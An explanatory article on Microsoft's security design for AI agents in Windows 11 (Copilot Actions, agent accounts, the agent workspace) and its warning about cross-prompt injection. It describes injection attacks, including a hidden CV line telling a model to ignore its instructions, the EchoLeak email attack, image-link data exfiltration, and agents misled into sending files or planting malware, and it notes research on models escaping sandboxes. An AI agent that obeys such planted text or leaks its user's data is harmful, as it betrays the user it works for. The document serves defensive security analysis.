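# Microsoft's security design for AI agents in Windows and its warning about cross-prompt injection

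## Cross-prompt injection and the Windows separations the design relies on

Copilot Actions, which Microsoft announced in October 2025, is an experimental AI agent for Windows 11 that works in a person's apps and files by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) accompanied the announcement and warned of cross-prompt injection, an attack in which text planted in a document or a window redirects the agent. Microsoft responded to this risk largely by containing the agent, which gets its own Windows account and works in its own session, the agent workspace, apart from the person's desktop. Windows has long used accounts and sessions to keep people who share a computer out of each other's files. How well they suit an agent depends on how the agent takes in text and what Windows checks before it lets a program access a file.

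### How an agent operates a computer

A language model takes in text (and, in current versions, images) and produces text. It cannot move a mouse, so a separate program, which developers call a harness, does that. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a developer guide to operating a desktop with Claude models, uses the example of a user who wants a picture of a cat saved to the desktop.

The harness sends the model that request and a list of available actions. Anthropic's list has 17, including taking a screenshot, clicking at a point, scrolling and typing a string. The model's first action is typically to take a screenshot, so the harness captures the screen and sends back the image. The model then replies with, for example, a left click and the pixel coordinates of the browser icon. The harness performs the click, captures the changed screen and sends the new image. This continues until the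 model replies without an action or the harness reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Anthropic calls this the "agent loop". OpenAI's *Computer use* describes essentially the same cycle for that company's models.

The rounds run without the user, and they can run fast because the model may return several actions at once (click here, type this, take a screenshot). One batch can finish a multistep job, so Anthropic tells developers who want a person to confirm risky steps to put the check before each individual action. In Anthropic's sample code, the harness adds every result to a running history and sends the whole history with the next request, so a sentence in an early screenshot is still part of the model's input many rounds later.

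An AI agent can do some things without going through the screen by using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect to apps and system tools and use their functions through defined calls. An MCP server is the software that offers those functions. Microsoft's *Advancing Windows for AI development* (2025) names the Windows file system as one thing agents could reach this way.

### One stream for instructions and data

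Microsoft (2025) described the attack and its own defences in July 2025. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page. The software combines the page's text with the user's request and gives both to the model. If an attacker wrote the page, the model may mistake the attacker's text for an instruction. In the agent loop, the software combines text in this way every round. Anthropic's interface returns each screenshot in a new user-role message with a label marking it as the result of an action, which is useful, but the model receives the label as more input.

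Older software can keep instructions separate from data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes the comparison with databases. For years attackers typed database commands into web forms, and databases ran them. Developers fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from whatever the visitor typed, so the database engine can never run the visitor's text. A language model has no equivalent, because it predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that operation separates instructions from data. The article gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may well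 do it.

According to Microsoft, an attacker can place malicious instructions in a plain text file, an email, a shared document, an image or the data that a tool returns. The attacker can hide them from the user with white text on a white background or non-printing characters. If an agent works from screenshots, any window it looks at can also carry the attack.

Suppliers acknowledge that the problem persists. Anthropic has trained its models to resist planted instructions and runs classifiers over the screenshots, but it warns that Claude sometimes follows commands found in content against the user's wishes. OpenAI tells developers to treat screenshots, PDFs and emails as untrusted and to accept only the user's direct instructions as permission. It supplies wording for that rule, but developers add it to the agent's instructions, so the rule is also text that the model has to weigh against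 other text.

Cross-prompt injection, which Microsoft abbreviates to XPIA (the A is for "attack"), is also called indirect prompt injection. Microsoft uses both names in a post on its research into the problem, and Microsoft (2025), writing for developers about MCP, expands the abbreviation as "cross-domain prompt injection".

In cross-prompt injection, the user asks for something harmless, but the agent follows instructions planted in a third party's text, such as Microsoft's example of instructions hidden in a SharePoint file. The user is the victim, whereas someone who types "ignore your rules" into a chat window is attacking the system directly, which Microsoft calls user prompt injection. A filter that looks for bad requests from the user will not catch cross-prompt injection, and the steps the agent then takes (open a file, send a message) may each look like ordinary work.

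*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes a complete cross-prompt injection attack on one of Microsoft's own products. The security startup Aim Security found the flaw, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in the Office apps. An attacker sent an email with hidden instructions. Copilot, which scans the user's mail in the background, read the message without the user clicking anything, searched internal files for sensitive data and then concealed where the instructions had come from. Microsoft said that it had fixed the flaw and that no customers were affected, though according to Aim the fix took five months and a first attempt in April was inadequate. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, blamed the use of trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". He sells protection against such attacks, which is a reason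 to treat his view with some caution, but Microsoft makes the same diagnosis.

Microsoft divides defences against injection into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model produces. Spotlighting, a technique from the company's researchers, is probabilistic. The software marks outside text, for instance by putting a special character between all its words or by encoding it in base64, and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences, but it calls the deterministic detection of injections an open research problem and says that its approach does not depend on blocking every injection.

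David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully solve the problem as developers solved the database one. That judgement is about the model itself, and a system built around a model can do better. Microsoft's researchers describe one such design, FIDES, which they say prevents injection deterministically by controlling how information flows through the agent. An operating system's access rules work similarly, because they apply regardless of what the model has read.

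### Accounts, rights and access control lists

Every program on a Windows PC runs under an account. An administrator account has almost full control of the machine. Microsoft's *Manage User Accounts in Windows* lists powers that include changing settings, installing software and reading all files, and advises people to use standard accounts for daily work. A standard account lets someone use the computer without that control.

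Windows gives each program an access token that records the account it runs under, the groups that account belongs to and the current logon session. Microsoft's *How User Account Control works* explains that when one program starts another, the new program inherits the first one's token. If an agent running under its own account opens a spreadsheet program, that program would therefore normally have the agent account's rights, not the human user's.

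Files and folders carry the other half of the arrangement, the access control list (ACL). Microsoft's *Security Descriptor* describes it as, in concept, a list of pairs, each consisting of an account and the rights that account has. Take a PC with two accounts, Maria and Agent, and a folder of invoices with this list:

| Account | Rights on the folder "Invoices" |
|---|---|
| Maria | Read and change |
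| Agent | Read |

A program running as Agent tries to open a file in the folder. The file has inherited the folder's list, so Windows goes down the entries, finds one that gives Agent the right to read, and opens the file. When the program tries to save a change, Windows refuses because no entry gives Agent the right to write. No rule against writing is needed, because Windows denies any access that an entry doesn't grant. If Maria deletes the second line, Agent can no longer read the folder either, but her own programs are unaffected.

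Real lists have complications, and a few of them bear on agents:

- An entry can name a group, and rights add up. If the list also let a group change files, and Agent belonged to that group, Agent could change the invoices after all.
- An entry can deny access as well as allow it. Microsoft's *How AccessCheck Works* shows that the order counts, since Windows stops reading once an entry settles the request.
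- An object with no such list at all is open to everyone.
- The account that creates a file owns it by default, and an owner can always change the permissions, according to Microsoft's *Access control overview*.

The most important limitation here is that Windows checks whether an account has the right to do something, but not why the request was made. The agent may be collecting Maria's invoices because she asked it to total them, or because it is following an instruction written in one of them. Windows receives the same request from the same account in both cases.

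### Sessions, and what counts as a security boundary

ACLs protect files, but an agent that works by looking and clicking could see and do a lot without opening a file itself. If it shared Maria's desktop, it could see her open mail and click in any app where she had already signed in. Separate logon sessions are meant to prevent this. When someone signs in, Windows opens a session with its own desktop and running programs, and two people can have sessions open on one PC at the same time. The stated goal is that one session "cannot access or tamper with another user logon session without being authorized".

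That wording comes from the Windows servicing criteria, in which Microsoft explains which reported flaws it will fix with a security update. If a flaw defeats the purpose of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough, Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance for supported versions where that is commercially reasonable. Otherwise, the flaw normally waits for a future version of Windows, and Microsoft may not fix it at all.

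In these criteria, a security boundary is a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. The listed boundaries include those between users, sessions and processes (running programs), and those around virtual machines and the kernel, the core of the operating system. A component is not a boundary unless Microsoft names it as one. Microsoft lists ACL enforcement separately, as a security feature, and also intends to fix vulnerabilities in it.

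Other protections are only "defense-in-depth", meaning that they are useful but have known limits, and Microsoft does not promise to fix ways around them. Some seem well suited to restraining a misbehaving agent, such as Controlled Folder Access, which guards chosen folders against suspicious apps, and User Account Control (UAC), which asks for consent before a program gets administrator rights. Microsoft's reasoning for both is that an attacker would still need to breach a real boundary or fool the user.

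Microsoft introduced administrator protection, the intended replacement for UAC, as a "new security boundary" that uses a separate hidden account. A researcher at Google Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability hunters, found nine ways to get past it and silently gain full administrator rights, and Microsoft fixed everything he reported. When Microsoft calls a feature a security boundary, it is committing to fix ways around it, not guaranteeing that none exist.

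The criteria also show why an agent should not run as an administrator. Microsoft recognises no security boundary between an administrator and the Windows kernel, because administrators can turn off security features and uninstall updates. An agent with those powers could disable the protections meant to contain it.

### The confused deputy

The user and session boundaries both keep out only those who lack authorisation. An agent has authorisation, because its account and its entry in the access control list are there to grant it.

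Security engineers have long called the resulting problem the confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate rights that someone else tricks into using them on their behalf. Suppose a supplier sends Maria an invoice with a hidden instruction to send the contents of the folder to an outside address. The supplier has no account on her PC and can't open the folder, but the agent can, and it reads the instruction while doing the job Maria gave it. If it obeys, the contents are sent out even though Windows has enforced every rule correctly.

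Getting the data out may also be easy. Microsoft describes an attack on chat assistants in which the planted text makes the model produce an image link whose web address contains the stolen data. When the user's browser loads the image, it sends the data to the attacker's server without anyone clicking. Even if an agent can only call a tool whose effects an outsider can observe, it could leak data one bit at a time by calling the tool or not calling it.

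Microsoft probably has nothing to patch in Windows in this case, because no account accessed anything that its ACLs denied it. The company treats a prompt injection as a vulnerability when it has a security impact, such as leaked data or actions the user never intended, but it judges these cases under separate criteria for AI products.

Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable", so developers can only limit the damage. He likes a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under a strict version of this rule, Maria's agent would lose access to the other invoices as soon as it opened one from a supplier. That would be safe, but nearly useless for an assistant that has to read other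 people's documents and act with its owner's rights. An ordinary ACL doesn't work this way anyway, because it gives an account the same access before and after the account's programs have read something hostile.

David C estimates the damage by imagining that the attacker has direct control of the agent's tools and asking what the worst they could do is. On Maria's PC, anyone who can send her an invoice should be assumed able to read the whole folder and send it anywhere the agent can send things.

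## The design announced in October 2025

Microsoft had named the confused deputy problem five months before it announced Copilot Actions. At its Build developer conference on 19 May 2025, the company said that Windows 11 would support MCP, and David Weston explained in Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) how Windows would secure the protocol. He wrote that cross-prompt injection could let an attacker carry out a confused deputy attack. Such an attack on a simple chat app might leak whatever the app remembers, but with MCP the attacker might be able to run code on the PC remotely, which Weston ranked as the most severe kind of attack.

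### The plan for MCP in May 2025

Weston listed eight threats, with cross-prompt injection first. Several of the others arose because developers were writing MCP servers quickly, often with little security review. A server that fails to check its input can run an attacker's commands. A careless or malicious server can offer an agent dangerous functions, which Weston called tool poisoning. An unvetted public registry could spread such servers widely. Authentication was weak because the OAuth sign-in standard was optional in MCP and developers were improvising. An agent with all of its user's rights could expose the user's credentials, and a compromised agent that wasn't isolated could affect the whole session or PC.

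A year later, the US National Security Agency warned in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) of risks missing from Weston's list, such as agents that accept one another's output without checking it and long-lived contexts that leak or blend information.

Microsoft's main control was a proxy in Windows that would pass every request between agents and MCP servers. If Maria's agent wanted to open an invoice through an MCP server for files, the request would first go to the proxy, which would check the agent's identity, check that Maria had approved this agent for this tool, and record the call. Microsoft also promised to isolate the servers and restrict each to the privileges it had declared.

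Windows would list only servers that met a minimum standard. Developers would have to sign a server's code, give its package an identity, declare the privileges it needed and have its interfaces tested for security. A server also couldn't change the definitions of its tools while it was running. A model reads those definitions to work out what each tool does, so a server that could rewrite them after the user's approval could add new instructions.

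These controls limit what a misled agent can reach, but none stops the model from following planted instructions. Weston mentioned defences closer to the model, such as "prompt isolation and dual-LLM validation", but only as plans. The proxy also handles only MCP traffic. If an agent opens Maria's mail program and clicks Send, it makes no MCP request for the proxy to block. Copilot Actions works by clicking, so Microsoft had to contain it another way.

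### The four principles

Microsoft published its design for Copilot Actions on 16 October 2025. Thurrott's *Microsoft Explains How It Will Secure AI Agents in Windows 11* attributes the post to Dana Huang, the corporate vice president for Windows security. An existing web version of Copilot Actions could already book a restaurant table or order groceries. The Windows version would update documents, organise files and send emails, using the apps and data on the PC.

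Huang gave two reasons for caution. The first was that models sometimes hallucinate and do unexpected things even when nobody is attacking them. The second was cross-prompt injection, for which she reused Weston's definition almost word for word. She set four principles for agents that use the new Windows features.

Agents get their own accounts, separate from users' accounts, so Windows can apply different rules to agents and people. A user can share a folder with an agent as they would with another person.

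Agents also start with limited privileges and get more only when the user grants them. The user can revoke those added privileges at any time. According to Huang, an agent can't make changes to the device without the user's intervention. In the preview, however, the agent's starting access included known folders such as Documents, Downloads and Desktop, where many people keep most of the files they care about.

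A trusted source must sign any agent that integrates with Windows, so that Windows can block the agent if it misbehaves. Microsoft calls this requirement "operational trust".

The privacy principle is the vaguest. Windows will "support" agents in collecting data only for clearly defined purposes, and will help them follow Microsoft's privacy statement and its standard for responsible AI. Windows can check an account, a permission or a signature, but Huang named no comparable mechanism for privacy. *Copilot Actions Expands Every Threat Vector Microsoft Already Fucked Up*, a hostile commentary from the same week, dismisses these documents as promises without technical enforcement, which seems fair for this principle.

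### How a task runs

Microsoft put the principles into practice with four "building blocks": user control, agent accounts, agent workspace and user transparency. A user would encounter them in roughly that order.

User control means that Copilot Actions stays off until someone turns on the experimental agentic features setting. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the support page for the setting, states that only an administrator can turn it on and that it then applies to everyone on the PC. People with standard accounts on a shared computer therefore can't make this choice for themselves.

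Windows creates agent accounts only after that. They are standard accounts, without administrator privileges. Each agent has its own account and permissions, and sharing a folder with one agent doesn't share it with another.

Windows starts a separate session for the agent to work in. Microsoft's *Remote Desktop Sessions* explains that each Remote Desktop session has its own ID and its own "window station", the object that holds its desktops. ADMIN Magazine points out that programs in one user's session can't reach the network drives or forwarded printers in another's. Windows treats the agent much like a second person using the computer. Early users who tried to shut down while Copilot Actions had a conversation open could get a warning that someone else was still using the PC.

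Maria describes the job in her own words, and the agent attempts it in desktop and web applications, as Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) explains to testers. The agent loop runs as usual, except that the agent takes screenshots of the workspace's desktop and clicks there. Maria can still use her own screen and mouse.

Every app that the agent opens runs under the agent account. A browser normally keeps saved passwords and sign-ins in the profile of the account that runs it, so a browser in the workspace should start signed out of Maria's mail. *Copilot Actions Expands Every Threat Vector Microsoft Already Fucked Up* warns that a hijacked agent could launch browsers with saved credentials. That warning would apply in Maria's own session, but in the workspace the attack would probably work only if she had signed in there herself. She might well do so, since many tasks need a signed-in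 website. In Microsoft's cloud service for agents, people can take control to enter credentials and then hand control back, according to Help Net Security's *Windows 365 for Agents brings managed cloud PCs to autonomous workflows* (2026).

A separate account also makes the agent's work easier to trace. In November 2025, Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) introduced an Agent ID, distinct from the user's, for auditing each action. *Preparing for what's next* (2025) adds that administrators can follow agent accounts with the event log tools they already use. Maria's employer could then tell that the agent, and not Maria, had sent a file, though the account name alone wouldn't show why the agent sent it.

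The last building block is user transparency, which lets Maria follow the agent's progress, approve steps and take over at any time. Catching an attack this way depends on her watching, but Microsoft presents the workspace as a place where agents finish tasks in the background while people do something else.

User approval could make up for that, but Microsoft did not commit to always asking for it. Microsoft wrote that Copilot Actions "may request additional user approval" for sensitive steps or important decisions, and its Windows documentation says "might request". Weston had been firmer in May, when he wrote that Windows must bring sensitive operations to the user's attention. The support page goes further and lists user approval of all actions as a goal.

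The October text also doesn't define a sensitive step or specify whether the model or a fixed rule decides when to ask for approval. If the model decides, text that can make it email the invoices can probably also make it skip asking. A rule outside the model, such as requiring confirmation before every outgoing email, would not have that weakness, but it would interrupt Maria more often, and she might start approving things without reading them.

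### Signing and revocation

A software publisher signs a program with a secret key. The signing tool computes a digest (a short string of characters that depends on every byte of the program) and uses the key to turn it into a signature. Anyone can check the signature with the publisher's public key, which a certificate ties to the publisher's name. When Windows checks the program, it computes the digest again. If someone has altered the program, the new digest doesn't match the signed one and the check fails.

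This also gives Microsoft a way to stop a bad agent. If a company's agent turns out to copy its users' files, the issuer of the company's certificate can revoke the certificate, and Windows can then refuse software that relies on it. Antivirus software can also block the agent. Microsoft describes certificate validation and antivirus as "defense-in-depth measures", which its promise to fix flaws does not cover.

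The same approach applies to agent connectors. By default, the On-Device Registry offers agents only connectors that are properly packaged and signed, although developers can relax this requirement for testing on a PC in developer mode.

None of this helps when an attacker has misled a genuine agent. The hidden line in Maria's invoice doesn't change the agent's program, so the digest still matches and the signature is still valid. *Copilot Actions Expands Every Threat Vector Microsoft Already Fucked Up* makes the same point, and it is correct here.

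Revocation doesn't help much either. Maria's copy of Copilot Actions is the same as everyone else's, so blocking that version would take the agent away from every user. A newly signed version with the same kind of model would have the same weakness. Signing could still help with a later step of an attack. If the planted text contains an instruction to install a second, malicious agent, Windows can refuse to integrate that agent unless a trusted source has signed it.

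### Four places to run an agent

Microsoft could have run the agent in Maria's own session or in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own copy of Windows. Windows Sandbox is a temporary virtual machine that starts with a clean copy of Windows and deletes everything inside when the user closes it.

| Where the agent runs | What separates it from the user | What remains afterwards | Cost |
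|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own session | Nothing, since it has the same account and desktop | Everything it changed | Very little, but agent and user share one mouse and keyboard |
| A separate session with an agent account | Permissions and the session boundary, within one copy of Windows | Changes to shared files, and sometimes the agent's profile | Memory and processor time for the agent's apps |
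| Windows Sandbox | A virtual machine | Only changes to folders shared with it | Memory for a second Windows, and apps to install each time |
| An ordinary virtual machine | A virtual machine | Everything on its disk until someone resets it | Memory, disk space and a second Windows to keep updated |

Running an agent in the user's own session is the worst choice for security. Windows would give the agent all of the user's rights, and an access control list couldn't distinguish the agent from the user.

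Microsoft says it prefers a session to a virtual machine because, for common operations, a session is more efficient than "a full virtual machine such as Windows Sandbox" while still providing isolation. The workspace's use of memory and processor time rises and falls with the agent's activity. Microsoft already gave this reason in the October version of the page. It offers no measurements, but the claim is plausible because a virtual machine has to run a second operating system.

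Convenience was probably another reason. Microsoft wanted an agent that could use what people already have on their PCs, and an agent in a session can open any app available to all users of the PC. In Windows Sandbox, Maria would have to install her spreadsheet program and share the invoice folder before every job.

This choice means that the agent shares a kernel with the rest of the PC. An attacker who controls the agent and knows a flaw that lets a standard account take over the kernel gets the whole PC, including Maria's account. If the agent ran in a virtual machine, the same flaw would give the attacker only the virtual machine, and the attacker would need a second flaw, in the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), to get out.

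Of the two outcomes Microsoft's warning mentions, a virtual machine would have made little difference to data theft but more to installed malware. If Maria shares the invoice folder with a virtual machine that has internet access, a planted instruction can still get the agent to send out the invoices. But malware in Windows Sandbox disappears when she closes the sandbox, while malware in the agent workspace runs on her real copy of Windows, though without her rights.

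It is less clear how much of the workspace survives a task. Microsoft acknowledged that on some company PCs, Windows kept agent account profiles after the conversation ended. The company called this a known issue and said it was working on a fix, so it apparently intends Windows to delete them. Deleting the profiles wouldn't undo what the agent had changed in Maria's Documents folder.

Microsoft sells businesses a cloud version of the virtual machine option, called Windows 365 for Agents. An agent takes a cloud PC from a shared pool, does its task and returns the machine. Help Net Security reports that this suits billing by use. Microsoft's *Agent session lifecycle* calls the result a disposable workspace. Running in the cloud keeps a compromised agent off the user's computer, but the agent can work only on data it can reach from there.

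By June 2026, Microsoft also had plans for small local virtual machines. *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) mentions research showing that language models are becoming able to escape sandboxes, and recommends "micro-VMs" for agents that process sensitive data or run untrusted code. An agent with access to somebody's Documents folder will often process sensitive data, so by Microsoft's later advice, a session looks like the weaker option for much of what Copilot Actions does.

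### The Remote Desktop claim

Microsoft describes the workspace only as a separate Windows session. *Copilot Actions Expands Every Threat Vector Microsoft Already Fucked Up* says it is specifically a Remote Desktop child session, but gives no source.

Child sessions are an existing Windows feature and would be a natural choice. Microsoft's *Child Sessions* says they date back to Windows 8 and describes a Remote Desktop connection that a PC makes to itself. The connection opens a second session, which is tied to the user's first session and ends when it does. Other companies have used the feature for similar work. UiPath's *PiP*, a guide to software that automates office tasks, explains how to run an automation in a child session while the user keeps working and watches it in a preview window.

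Two details don't fit this claim, however. Windows allows only one active and connected child session at a time, whereas Microsoft says that each agent has its own workspace. A child session also appears to sign in as the person who opened it, and UiPath asks for that person's Windows credentials. The agent workspace, however, runs under a different account. Microsoft may have adapted the feature, so the claim is plausible but unconfirmed.

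It would also be less alarming than the commentary suggests. At least two of the serious Remote Desktop vulnerabilities the article lists from 2024 and 2025 require the PC to connect to a malicious server, and a child session connects only to the PC it runs on. The article nevertheless treats every serious Remote Desktop flaw as a possible way into the workspace.

### The security boundary claim

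In the October post, Microsoft wrote that the workspace is "built on recognized security boundaries that Microsoft will defend" under its servicing criteria. Those criteria don't list the agent workspace itself as a boundary, so the promise applies to the boundaries it is built on. The post doesn't name them, but the boundaries between users and between sessions fit the design.

In June 2026, Microsoft specified that a session isolates the desktop, clipboard, windows and input devices. A program in the agent's session therefore shouldn't be able to put a fake password box on Maria's desktop, type into her apps or read what she has just copied. If a researcher finds a way to do any of these from the workspace, the servicing criteria apply. That is a substantial commitment for an experimental feature. Microsoft could not have made it for an agent running in Maria's own session, because no boundary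 would separate the agent from her.

Shared folders are a deliberate exception to these boundaries. An agent with access to the known folders can write to them as well as read them. A planted instruction could make the agent download a malicious program and save it in Maria's Downloads folder under the name of a supplier's invoice. If she later opened the file, it would run in her session with all her rights, and the agent would not have broken through any boundary to put it there.

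## The November 2025 preview and Microsoft's warning

Microsoft gave testers the first version of this design on 17 November 2025, a month after announcing it. Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26220.7262 (Dev & Beta Channels)* (2025) introduced a build containing the experimental agentic features setting. Microsoft released the build to two of the channels through which members of the Windows Insider Program try unfinished versions of Windows. Copilot Actions came separately, in an update to the Copilot app that Microsoft offered in every Insider channel, though not in the European Economic Area.

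Both parts reached people gradually, so a tester could have the setting but no agent to use with it. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI Agent feature* (2025) reported on 18 November that the switch was there but the workspace didn't work yet. Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users*, apparently from the same day, found that no AI apps supported it. Few reporters could have watched the agent at work, so much of the early coverage drew on Microsoft's documents.

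Microsoft started with a "narrow set of use cases", such as sorting holiday photos, converting files, organising the Downloads folder and extracting information from a PDF. The last two are awkward choices for a first test because downloaded files and PDFs often contain text that someone else wrote.

### One switch for the whole PC

The setting is off by default, and when an administrator turns it on, it applies to every user. Windows stores it as a single value in the machine-wide part of the registry (the Windows database of settings), according to Brink's user-forum tutorial, *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11*.

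An administrator who turns the setting on has to confirm the choice in a dialog. Slashdot's *Microsoft Warns Its Windows AI Feature Brings Data Theft and Malware Risks* quotes the dialog's warning that the feature is still in testing and "may impact the performance or security of your device". If Maria turns the setting on for a PC she shares with her son, who has a standard account, it is on for him too. No agent starts working for him until he asks one to, but he probably never sees the warning.

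Microsoft's support page describes the same switch as "a security feature" with "no AI capabilities on its own". That is literally true, since the accounts and workspace it allows are there to contain an agent. But Copilot Actions stays off until someone turns the switch on, so the dialog is a better guide than the support page for anyone deciding whether to have an agent on the PC.

### What the warning covers

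In the first sentence of its two-sentence warning on the support page, Microsoft acknowledges that AI models have functional limitations and "occasionally may hallucinate and produce unexpected outputs", but it doesn't say how often. An agent's outputs are clicks and keystrokes, so this kind of error can delete the wrong photo rather than just give the user a wrong answer, as it would with a chatbot.

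The second sentence is a warning that agentic applications bring "novel security risks, such as cross-prompt injection". The risk was new to Windows in the sense that Windows had not had an agent like this before, but Microsoft had already faced it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, where it had to fix EchoLeak.

Microsoft then explains that in this attack, "malicious content embedded in UI elements or documents can override agent instructions". UI elements are parts of a program's interface, such as buttons, labels and message boxes. Copilot Actions reads the screen, so an attacker who controls some of the text on a web page the agent visits doesn't have to get a file onto Maria's PC.

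The sentence ends with two possible outcomes, data exfiltration and malware installation. Exfiltration is easier to cause because the agent handles files and uses websites. Installing malware is a little harder because a standard account can't normally install software for the whole PC, but many programs don't need to be installed that way.

The two named outcomes are again only examples ("actions like"), and some obvious ones are missing. Even without malware, an agent that can change files can also wipe or corrupt them, and an agent that can send email can send it in Maria's name.

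### An October sentence in November's news

Microsoft had published both sentences, word for word, a month before the preview, in the 16 October post that announced the design. Nevertheless, Privacy Guides' *Windows Announces “Experimental Agentic Features,” Admits Potential for Prompt Injection and Malware* presented the warning as an admission that came with the new feature, and Windows Central described the support page as a new document. According to Slashdot, Ars Technica reported that Microsoft had added the sentence about hallucination to the support page that week. That may be true of the page, but the sentence had already appeared in the October post.

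TechRadar's *I get why some people are suddenly freaking out about AI agents* correctly notes that the support page dated from October. It suggests that people began reading the fine print once Copilot Actions was available, which seems the most likely explanation for the sudden concern.

Windows Central also reported that the setting would be off by default because of the dangers. Microsoft had already promised this default in October as one of its security controls, so it was not a reaction to anything found in the preview.

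### How the advice to users changed

Microsoft did change the advice that accompanied the warning. In November, several outlets quoted the company as recommending that people "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications". These included Windows Central and It's FOSS, whose article *Microsoft's New Windows AI Feature Comes With Warnings About Malware* was shared by Slashdot on 23 November. Later copies of the support page instead recommend that people "read through this information and understand the security implications of enabling an agent".

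Under the first version, an administrator who doesn't understand the risks should leave the setting off. In the second, Microsoft asks people to read and understand, but doesn't say what they should do if they don't. The advice has also moved. Brink copied the first version from the passage about turning the setting on. The second version comes right after the warning, and the instructions for turning the setting on no longer include any such advice.

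The softer sentence was on the page by 30 November 2025, when Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Agents Malware* (2025) quoted it. The stronger one had probably gone by then, because the article also quoted the line about "no AI capabilities". In later copies of the page, that line follows the statement that the feature is off by default, where Brink's transcription has the stronger sentence. A copy from 29 April 2026, Microsoft (2025), still has the softer advice, as does one from 26 June.

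The evidence therefore suggests a change between about 18 and 30 November, but the exact day is unknown. Both sentences may also have been on the page at the same time for a while, since they belonged to different parts of it. It is also unclear whether the stronger sentence was there in October, because all dated quotations of it come from after the preview release.

Microsoft's list of revisions doesn't settle the matter. It gives 17 November for the rollout and 5 December for agent connectors, with nothing in between, and it doesn't mention the advice. The list is clearly incomplete, because Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (2025) found that the December revision also explained, after the outlet had contacted Microsoft, that Windows would ask for consent before giving an agent personal files. Some old text remained through every revision, and in June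 2026 the page still listed the agent workspace as arriving "in a release coming soon".

### The advice Microsoft declined to give

Neither version includes advice on how people can protect themselves. Ars Technica asked Microsoft what users should do to keep their devices from being compromised, but the company declined to give details, according to the Ars passage that Slashdot quotes.

Microsoft had published a little practical guidance elsewhere. In the post announcing the Copilot Actions rollout, it asked testers to monitor the agent's work closely. On the support page, it said that an administrator could prevent agents from accessing an app by installing it only for particular users, and that turning off the whole setting would block agents from the personal folders.

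Microsoft's *Copilot Web Actions* is more specific about the web version of Copilot Actions, warning that the agent can "be deceived by malicious instructions hidden on web pages" and urging particular care with email and banking. That advice applies at least as well to an agent that can open a browser on someone's PC and access their files.

Good advice about this attack is hard to write. Telling users not to open suspicious documents is of little use when the instructions may be in white text on a white background. Limiting what a misled agent could reach does help. Maria could move her tax records out of the folders she shares, avoid signing in to her email inside the workspace, and keep the agent away from documents sent by strangers. Each of these steps makes the agent less useful, which may be part of the reason Microsoft did not recommend them.

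### Three goals and six principles

The support page also sets out what Microsoft wants its controls to achieve. It gives three goals:

- Non-repudiation, meaning that nobody can later deny or misattribute an action. People must be able to observe everything an agent does and tell it apart from what the user did.
- Confidentiality. An agent that uses protected data must meet or exceed the security and privacy standards that apply to that data.
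- Authorization. "Users approve all queries for user data as well as actions taken."

Microsoft wrote the goals in the present tense, so they are easy to misread as a description of the product. The preview partly met the first goal, because agents had their own accounts and users could review what an agent had done. It did not meet the third as written, because Copilot Actions only "may" ask before a sensitive step. Taken literally, the third goal would require Maria to approve every click, which would defeat the purpose of an agent that works in the background.

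Under the second goal, if only Maria and her accountant may read a payroll file, an agent that summarises the file would have to protect the summary just as strictly. Microsoft described nothing in the preview that would enforce this.

The six principles that follow differ from the four in the October post. For example, they omit signing but include separate principles for logging and supervision.

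| Subject | What Microsoft wrote | What the preview offered |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Agents are open to attack, and it "must" be possible to contain their actions | Agent accounts and the agent workspace |
| Logging | Agents "must be able to" produce logs, and Windows "should be able to" verify their actions with a tamper-evident audit log | A view of the actions taken, but no tamper-evident log that Microsoft described |
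| Supervision | Users "should be able to" review an agent's steps, approve its plan and monitor it | Monitoring and takeover, with approval requests that "may" appear |
| Least privilege | An agent "must not" have more rights than its user, and its privileges "should be granular, specific and time bound" | Standard accounts without administrator rights, but broad folder access |
| Access to the agent | Administrators and the system itself "should not have special access" to an agent, only its owner | No mechanism that Microsoft described |
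| Privacy | Windows "will support" agents in processing data only for clearly defined purposes | No mechanism that Microsoft described |

The preview came closest to meeting the containment principle, which Windows accounts and sessions were already suited to. The least-privilege principle requires much more than they can do. Under it, Microsoft also requires that agents be able to access sensitive information, such as credit card data, only in specific contexts that the user has authorised. An access control list applies to files and folders regardless of their contents. If Maria's card number is in a text file in Documents, an agent with access to Documents can read it during any task.

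The principle on access to the agent conflicts with how Windows normally works, because an administrator can read all files on the PC. Keeping administrators away from an agent would require some new protection. The principle is presumably meant to stop someone who has taken over an administrator account from taking over the agent too.

Press reports differed on whether the tamper-evident log was a requirement or an existing feature. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Highlights Security Risks Introduced by New Agentic AI Feature* kept Microsoft's "should". On 30 November, Windows Latest listed tamper-evident logs alongside separate accounts and limited permissions, as if agents already had all of them. Microsoft had encouraged this reading a little by calling the workspace "auditable" when it released Copilot Actions. But an ordinary record of events also makes a system auditable, and neither the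 October post nor the support page describes a tamper-evident log in operation.

One common way to build such a log is to store with each entry a digest of the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, its digest no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, and a check reveals the change. To hide it, the attacker would have to recalculate every digest that follows, and copies kept on another machine would still reveal the change.

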